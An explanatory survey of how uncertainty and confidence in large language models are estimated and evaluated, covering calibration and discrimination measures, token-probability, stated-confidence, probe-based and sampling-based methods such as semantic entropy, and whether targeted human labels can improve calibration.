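# Uncertainty estimation in large language models and whether targeted human feedback can reduce it

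## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous amount of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. Their answers are often right, but wrong answers usually sound just as fluent and confident, so tone is of little help in telling them apart. Uncertainty estimation means estimating the probability that each answer is right. If these estimates are reliable, a clinic could pass doubtful answers to a doctor, and a company that pays people to check a model's work could direct them to the answers most likely to be wrong.

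Researchers call fluent but false statements hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because the usual ways of training and grading them reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### From next-token probabilities to an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

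$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the text in a vast collection as probable as it can. To write something new, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue the user's text when the user wants an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with text about an internet gambling law and plant breeders'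 rights.

Developers make an assistant out of this by further training, or fine-tuning. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict the picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the usual formula, in which $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected response:

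$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) notes that, because the reward attaches to single responses, a model would maximise it by putting all its probability on the best-scoring response, and only the penalty prevents this. After such training, a token's probability is no longer simply an estimate of how often people write that token.

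### The next token, the wording and the truth

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of Scotland?" to distinguish several kinds of variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model replies "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" 60% of the time, "It is Edinburgh" 35% of the time and "It is Glasgow" 5% of the time.

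The first token is then "The" with probability 60% and "It" with probability 40%. This near-even split is harmless because it concerns only how the reply begins. Most of the uncertainty about the wording of whole sentences is also harmless, because the two most common replies name the same city. Grouped by meaning, the replies are 95% Edinburgh and 5% Glasgow.

The 95% describes the model's output and doesn't show whether Edinburgh is actually the capital. Interpreting it as the model's degree of belief requires assuming that the spread of sampled answers matches the underlying belief, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls sampling faithfulness. Even a firm belief can be false. If Glasgow had repeatedly appeared as the capital in the training text, the same model might well have answered "Glasgow" 95% of the time.

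Wagner and Abend illustrate the gap with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates human writing should produce "heads" as often as people write it, which may not be 60% of the time. A model that must predict the next toss should always say "heads", because that gives the best chance of being right. Only a model asked for the probability itself should answer 60%. Each behaviour is correct for its task, but no single set of output probabilities can serve all three.

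Confidence is the probability of being correct that a model, or a method applied to it, assigns to an output. A probability over words needs a further step to become confidence. The model may include its confidence in its answer, which is called verbalised confidence, or a method may compute it from token probabilities or repeated samples.

### Calibration and discrimination

A language model's confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) illustrates it with a diagnostic system that gives some patients a 70% probability of having a disease. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of those patients have it. Likewise, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated language model gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is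 how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' absolute values.

The commonest measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

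The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25. At 60%, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The Brier score for all 200 answers is 0.245.

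The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5. The 200 answers include 130 right and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and ties in 4,500. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is about 0.555, barely better than chance.

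If we replace every confidence in the example with 65%, the model's overall accuracy, the ECE drops to zero because 65% of the answers are right. But a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6. Even the Brier score improves, from 0.245 to 0.2275. Conversely, if we give every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 40%, the ranking is perfect but the ECE is 0.40.

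Good calibration alone would not let a user filter out errors without also losing many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71 for discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. This loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Most of the published AUROCs that Yona and colleagues reviewed for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

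### Where the measures mislead

ECE depends on how the confidences are binned. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences cluster at a few numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary can move many answers into a different bin. A change of that size will not make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar ECEs.

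Opposite errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 75% of the time, both averages are 85% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy is noisier. Chatterjee and Barber explain that this problem can't be fully solved when confidence varies continuously. Any estimator of the version of ECE that squares the gaps will be badly off on average for some possible pattern of data, however large the sample, unless one assumes something about how smoothly the errors vary.

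Their alternative doesn't use bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, computes each answer's error (the outcome minus the confidence), and multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers. If the confidence is correct, the signs of neighbouring errors match only by chance, and the products average out to zero. If the confidence is too high or too low in some region, errors there tend to have the same sign, and the average becomes positive.

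A low ECE can also be misleading, because a model that is nearly always right can achieve one by reporting uniformly high confidence, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. At 97% accuracy, a model that reports 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of only 0.02. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Matta and colleagues stress that a score calibrated on a whole benchmark can be far off on parts of it. A model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about geography, yet appear well calibrated on a test that mixes the two.

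The Brier score squares each error, which removes its direction, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for stated confidence, also reports the plain average of $p_i-y_i$. In the example that average is +0.10, a sign of overconfidence. The Brier score also falls as questions get easier, so a difference in scores between two tests partly reflects how hard the tests are. AUROC does not take the level of confidence into account, and mixing very easy with very hard questions can raise it even if the confidence score does not separate right from wrong answers among the hard ones.

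All three measures require an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues for a broader notion of miscalibration, using the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. No single reply of "7" is an error, so ECE cannot detect the pattern.

### Ignorance and chance

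A model can be 50% confident for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the labels themselves, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no extra training will improve on 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that is used in a language with little text available. Someone buying human labels would therefore want them for cases of epistemic uncertainty.

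In practice, the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is hard to draw, mostly because it depends on what one may do to reduce the uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, gives the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, so the uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric, if the model must answer from those words alone, but one reply removes it if the model may ask which country the user means. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) adds questions with many right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal. A model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards because it has learned many correct answers, so the spread reflects neither missing knowledge nor noise.

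Researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty even in simple cases. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner with two remaining hypotheses, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses say it is near its minimum. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to people using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities each. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are worth keeping, particularly for choosing which cases a model should learn from next, as long as people define them when they use them.

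*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that collecting more data does not always reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Suppose that all the training examples come from situation A, where the label is a coin flip, while a hidden switch fixes the label in situation B. The uncertainty about B is ignorance, since a single label from B would remove it, but even a million examples from A would not reduce it. Young also shows that if B turns up occasionally, the number of ordinary examples the learner needs is inversely proportional to how often B occurs. If B makes up one case in 10,000, a few hundred labels drawn at random will probably miss it. This is a strong argument for choosing labels deliberately, although it assumes that somebody can find B.

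### Two ways to reduce uncertainty

"Reducing a model's uncertainty" can mean adding to its knowledge, so that more of its answers are right, or making its confidence match the knowledge it already has. Yona and colleagues call the first expanding the model's knowledge boundary and the second improving its awareness of that boundary. They argue that most progress on factual questions has been of the first kind.

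*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) observes that giving a model retrieved documents can make its answers more reliable without improving its ability to judge what it knows. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities after training, can lower expected calibration error (ECE) and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

The 200 answers from earlier show how the measures respond.

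| What changes | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 70 of 100 right at 90%, 60 of 100 right at 60% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| Same answers, with 90% lowered to 70% | 65% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| Ten more right answers in each group, and confidence ten points higher | 75% | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.567 |
| Twenty more right answers in the 90% group, same confidence | 75% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.700 |

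Lowering the model's confidence from 90% to 70% corrects its calibration but doesn't add to its knowledge of the world or change the ranking of its answers. In the next row, the model answers more questions correctly, but its confidence has risen by the same amount, so it is as overconfident as before.

In the last row, the model starts out overconfident, and its ECE falls to zero because its accuracy rises to match its unchanged confidence. A lower ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at judging its own answers, unless the experimenters also report accuracy. If an underconfident model becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same, its ECE gets worse.

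### Three claims about human labels

A label here is a person's judgement on a model's output: a mark of right or wrong on an answer, or a choice between two responses. Targeted labels are labels on cases picked because the model is uncertain about them. The hope that such labels will make a model's confidence more accurate runs together three claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

1. Training on labels improves calibration. A test compares calibration before and after, on questions the model has not trained on.
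2. Labels on uncertain cases teach a model more than labels on random ones. A test gives two copies of a model the same number of labels, targeted for one and random for the other, and compares how well they then perform the task.
3. Labels on uncertain cases improve calibration more than labels on random ones. A test needs the same two copies, and has to compare their calibration.

The last claim has the least evidence, because few experiments include both a random baseline and a measure of calibration. It also does not follow from the other two. Selecting uncertain cases changes the mix of questions, and calibration depends on that mix. Suppose a model is right on 90% of everyday questions but on only half of those selected for labelling. Feedback on the selected questions might improve its answers considerably, but a confidence score fitted to those questions would be too low for the rest.

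## How can uncertainty be estimated from a single answer?

To have people label the cases a model is unsure about, we first need to find those cases. The method that takes the least compute is to calculate a confidence score from a single answer. The score can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from asking the model whether the answer is true, from asking it for a confidence level, or from a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. A separately trained predictor can also judge the answer.

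| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Almost none |
| Asking "is this true?" | The probability of the model's reply | One short extra query |
| Stated confidence | Only the text | A few extra tokens |
| Activation probe | The model's internal values, and graded answers for training | Almost none |
| External predictor | Only the text, and graded answers for training | One run of another, usually smaller model |

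*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) presents the example question "Who was the first president of the United States?" in several formats. Suppose a model answers "George Washington". The scores for this answer below are invented.

### Token probabilities

The sequence likelihood, $P(y\mid x)$, is the probability that a model writes the answer $y$ in reply to the prompt $x$. As with any text, it is the product of the token probabilities, which the model computes anyway as it writes. But every extra token multiplies the product by a number that is at most one, so long answers look uncertain. If each token has a probability of 90%, the two-token answer "George Washington" scores 0.81, while an eight-token sentence naming the same man scores 0.43. The usual correction, which *MARS* (2024) credits to Malinin and Gales, takes the geometric mean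 of the answer's $T$ token probabilities. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean:

$$\bar P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)^{1/T}\qquad \text{perplexity}=\frac{1}{\bar P(y\mid x)}$$

Both answers now score 0.90, with a perplexity of 1.11. However, averaging can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine routine tokens at 99% and a name at 30%. Its sequence likelihood is 0.27, close to the probability of the name, but its length-normalised score is 0.88.

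Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue for returning to the plain sequence likelihood, but only that of the model's most likely answer. Most earlier measures implicitly use a logarithmic loss, which leads to an average over every answer the model might give, and estimating that average takes many samples. If the loss instead depends only on whether an answer is the most likely one, the uncertainty is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. Finding that answer exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate it by choosing the most probable token at each step. In their experiments, uncertainty estimates from this single answer were as good as or better than those from methods that sample several.

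Such rankings depend heavily on how the experimenters grade the answers. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), from the same group, compared grading by word overlap with grading by other language models. Averaged over several model judges, the single-answer score was among the three best methods in 38% of test settings. With the most favorable grading method, its share rose to 69%, and perplexity's rose from 13% to 44%. Answer length alone made the top three in 31% of settings under the averaged judges. Some of the success of sequence likelihood may therefore come from long answers being wrong more often.

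Token probabilities measure uncertainty best on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues listed Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson as options A, B and C and took the probability of each letter, so all of the probability for Washington fell on one token. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated in this format. In free text, the same probability is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low likelihood may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

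Even with lettered options, the probabilities mainly show which option is the best of those listed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Many companies also don't release token probabilities for their models, as Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio*.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also turned free-text answers back into a choice between letters. They showed the model the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "A" as the confidence, which they called P(True). "Washington" and "George Washington" should both lead to "A", so the number of ways to phrase the answer no longer matters.

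On trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, answers from the largest model tested were correct far more often when their P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. But with no worked examples in the prompt, the P(True) values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding up to 20 examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help rank correct answers above wrong ones.

The models were less accurate at judging their own answers than options written by people. One likely reason is that a model usually assigns a fairly high probability to the wrong answers it produces. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short questions, but this takes more compute than working from a single answer. Self-evaluation also can't catch an error that the model repeats when it checks itself. If a model has learned that John Adams was the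 first president, it will probably answer "John Adams" and then rate that answer as true.

### Stated confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced verbalised confidence in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, for example as "61%" or "medium". They compared this stated confidence with the token probability of the answer and with the probability of the word "True" placed after the answer.

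Different scores did best on different kinds of questions. Stated confidence did best on questions with many right answers, such as a request for any prime number below 208. Its Brier score there was 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for token probability and 0.337 for the "True" score. Stated confidence did worst on multiplication and division, where each question has one right answer. It scored 0.155, against 0.104 for token probability and 0.117 for the "True" score, and was slightly worse than giving every answer the same confidence, which would have scored 0.153.

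A user can now prompt almost any chat model to state its confidence as a number, even if the model's probabilities are hidden. For example, a model asked a question about George Washington might say it is 99% confident in its answer. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer. The number also changes with the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks ignore this problem by using a single prompt.

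Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered, stated their confidence, and later chose to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while recalibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, in the models and task it studied, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

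Hayes and colleagues tested stated confidence on 1,953 answers to 20 mostly difficult benchmarks and measured an AUROC of 0.610 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.299. They then applied Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve from the raw score to the probability of being right. ECE fell to 0.034, but AUROC stayed at 0.610 because the curve doesn't change the order of the answers.

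Asking a model for its confidence usually works better after it has answered than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence both before and after they solved each problem. In mathematics, their average AUROC was 0.61 before and 0.77 after, and their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. On logic questions, however, the estimates made before answering ranked the answers better.

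### Probes on the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, grade the model's answers, and fit a classifier that predicts the grades. The commonest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

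$$P(\text{right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

For the question about the first president, the probe might take the activations at the last token of "George Washington" and return 0.97. This takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a model's activations contain more information about correctness than the model expresses. Kale found that they do, in a study of five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with stated confidence, the best probes after the answer lowered ECE by 0.17 and raised AUROC by 0.10 on factual questions, and lowered ECE by 0.18 and raised AUROC by 0.15 on logic. The gains in mathematics were smaller. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for a forecasting model, with an ECE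 of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts the model stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time.

These calibration results favour the probe because it was trained on graded answers and the stated confidence was not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares probes with confidence scores taken from the model's output, before and after Platt scaling, which fits scores to graded answers. Before scaling, probes had the best ECE and Brier score. Afterwards, the output-based scores generally had lower ECEs than the probes, though a linear probe kept the best Brier score. Most of the probes' advantage in ECE may therefore come from the graded answers. That can't explain Kale's gains in AUROC, since Platt scaling would not have changed the ranking of the stated confidences.

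Even a better ranking might not show that the model has information about itself, because a probe could learn which questions are hard for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations on the same questions. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations generally gave no advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted one model's errors would mostly predict the other's too.

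Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other wrong. On these questions, they found that a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. They suggest that the factual advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved something from memory.

That explanation fits a finding in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Some hallucinations leave a distinctive pattern in the activations that probes detect well. But when a model recalls an association that leads to a false answer, its activations largely overlap with those behind true answers, and standard detection fails. For example, a probe might detect that a model is making up a president's name, but miss the error if the model has firmly learned the wrong name.

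How well a method appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 graded questions to find a direction in the activations that separates right from wrong answers. On factual multiple-choice tests, choosing answers by this direction beat token probabilities by up to 32 percentage points. But the comparison used the probabilities of each option's full wording, the format in which token probabilities do badly, so it is unclear whether the direction would also beat the probability of an option's letter.

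Probes also transfer poorly. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors well with probes on the tokens that carry the exact answer, but a probe trained on one skill worked only on tasks that needed similar skills. Servedio (2025) adds that many earlier studies relied on unrealistic synthetic statements, which provide little evidence about text that a model writes itself. On balance, probes on small open models seem to detect something that stated confidence misses, but the evidence that they beat a well-chosen score from the model's output is much weaker.

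### Judging the answer from outside

If the same questions tend to be hard for different models, a separate model should be able to predict errors from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio to do this by fine-tuning an open model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 graded answers from seven other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Pinocchio takes only the question and the answer as input and uses nothing from inside the model that answered. Its confidence is the probability it gives to a token meaning "correct".

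On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862. The best low-compute alternative, which combined stated confidence with answer length, reached 0.649. Pinocchio also averaged 0.814 on thirteen models it had not been trained on, including 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained. These are strong results for a method that needs only text, but they are below the 0.95 needed in Yona and colleagues' simulation to filter out errors without losing many correct answers.

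The headline figure partly reflects how much the 20 benchmarks differ in difficulty. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, to 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The predictor also receives the names of the benchmark and the answering model when they are available. Without them, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813 on the test set used for this comparison.

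Still, Pinocchio does more than detect hard questions. Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. They compared only answers to the same question, which held difficulty constant, and Pinocchio separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726.

Its calibration transferred much less well than its ranking. On four open models absent from the training data, the overall ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling on 100 randomly chosen graded answers per model reduced it to 0.076. A small random sample of labels can therefore substantially improve calibration when the ranking is already good. This makes random sampling a strong baseline for methods that select labels more carefully.

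### Estimating before the answer is complete

Some estimators need only part of an answer. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) estimate uncertainty from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Their method, Logit Magnitude, scores each token by the size of its largest positive logits and averages the few highest token scores. Generation stops once no new token has entered this highest-scoring group for a set number of steps.

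On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, this gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, an AUROC of 0.750 after an average of 11.7 tokens. The complete answers, which averaged 15.7 tokens, gave 0.751. The saving is small because the answers are short. Stopping early would save far more on long answers, but Zhu and colleagues did not test those.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, MetaUE, to predict the Logit Magnitude score from the prompt alone, before the language model writes an answer. Training required no graded answers, and MetaUE reached 0.717 on the same test. But it can only be as good as Logit Magnitude, which failed on medical records with Meta's Llama 3.

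Predicting success from the question is an older idea. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, and trained the model to predict beforehand what share of its answers would be correct. If asked who the first president was, for example, the model should predict a high share before it names anyone. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a story-completion task, where they were uniformly too low. Kale trained a predictor on activations from before the answer to match the output of a probe applied after it. This recovered much of the later probe's gain in calibration.

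### What one answer leaves out

Suppose a model's answer, "George Washington", has a sequence likelihood of 40%. The other 60% might belong to different ways of naming Washington, or to John Adams. A single answer doesn't show which. Finding out requires either sampling more answers and grouping them by meaning, as methods such as semantic entropy do, or asking the model a further question.

One answer also can't show how far the model's confidence depends on the particular parameters that training happened to produce. Aichberger and colleagues make this precise by imagining all the models that could plausibly have come out of the same training data. Let $y^*$ be the actual model's most likely answer, $\tilde y^*$ the most likely answer of one of the alternative models, and $p$ the probability under the actual model. The total uncertainty is then

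$$\underbrace{1-p(y^*\mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{p(y^*\mid x)-\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(\tilde y^*\mid x)\,]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the alternative models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data.

In this example, the actual model gives Washington 90% and Adams 5%, and differences in wording are ignored. If every alternative model gives the same probabilities, the second term is zero and the total uncertainty is 0.10. If half of them swap the two probabilities, the average probability for Washington is 0.475, so the second term is 0.425 and the total is 0.525. The actual model's answer and token probabilities are the same in both cases.

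The scores based on token probabilities estimate only the first term. Calling that term aleatoric is slightly inaccurate, because a model may also spread its probability widely when it has never learned the answer. The second term matters most to someone choosing cases to label, but computing it exactly would require considering every plausible setting of billions of parameters. Even if the total were near zero, all the plausible models could share the same mistake.

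## What does disagreement among repeated answers reveal?

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether its answers differ only in wording or also in meaning. If ten replies all name George Washington in some form, a low sequence likelihood probably reflects only the choice of words. If four of the ten name John Adams instead, the model is uncertain about the fact itself. Sampling needs only the text of the replies, so it also works on closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable. However, it requires generating several answers to every question, which takes more computation.

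### Counting votes

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used repeated sampling in a method called self-consistency to improve a model's answers. The model works through a problem several times, and the software returns the most common final answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the premise is that a complex problem has several routes to its one right answer, while errors lead to different wrong ones.

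The share of votes for an answer can also serve as its confidence. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes it as follows, where $\tilde y_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't:

$$\hat p(\hat y\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}[\tilde y_i=\hat y]$$

This estimate is noisy when there are few samples. If a model gives a particular answer 60% of the time in the long run, that answer's share among ten samples has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Halving the standard deviation takes forty samples.

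Software can easily count matching answers when they are numbers or option letters, but it must first group free-text answers by meaning.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the replies by meaning and then measure how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Their measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more groups. The algorithm has four steps:

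1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, meaning that each implies the other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
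4. Calculate the entropy of the groups $C_i$:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\,\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

A second language model judges whether the answers entail each other, and its input must include the question. "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of the method estimates each group's probability as its share of the samples.

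Take ten replies to the question about the first president, all worded differently. Six name Washington, three name Adams and one names Jefferson. With logarithms to base 2, which give the entropy in bits, the discrete version comes to

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 1.30$$

Counting each of the ten wordings as a different answer would give an entropy of $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits, the maximum for ten samples. This entropy would still be 3.32 bits if all ten replies named Washington, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

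Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, not the probability that any one of them is right. If six of ten replies name Washington, his share of the votes is 60% whether the other four all name Adams or name four different people, but the entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.77 bits in the second. Converting entropy into confidence requires fitting a curve to graded answers, as in Platt scaling.

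Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the model's activations. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different set, while semantic entropy needs no training. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

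The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The algorithm put them in separate groups and flagged the question as uncertain.

### Partial agreement

Later variants replace the yes-or-no grouping with a score for how closely each pair of answers agrees. An exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so the BSkyB answers would count as roughly half a match. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the formulas for many of these variants.

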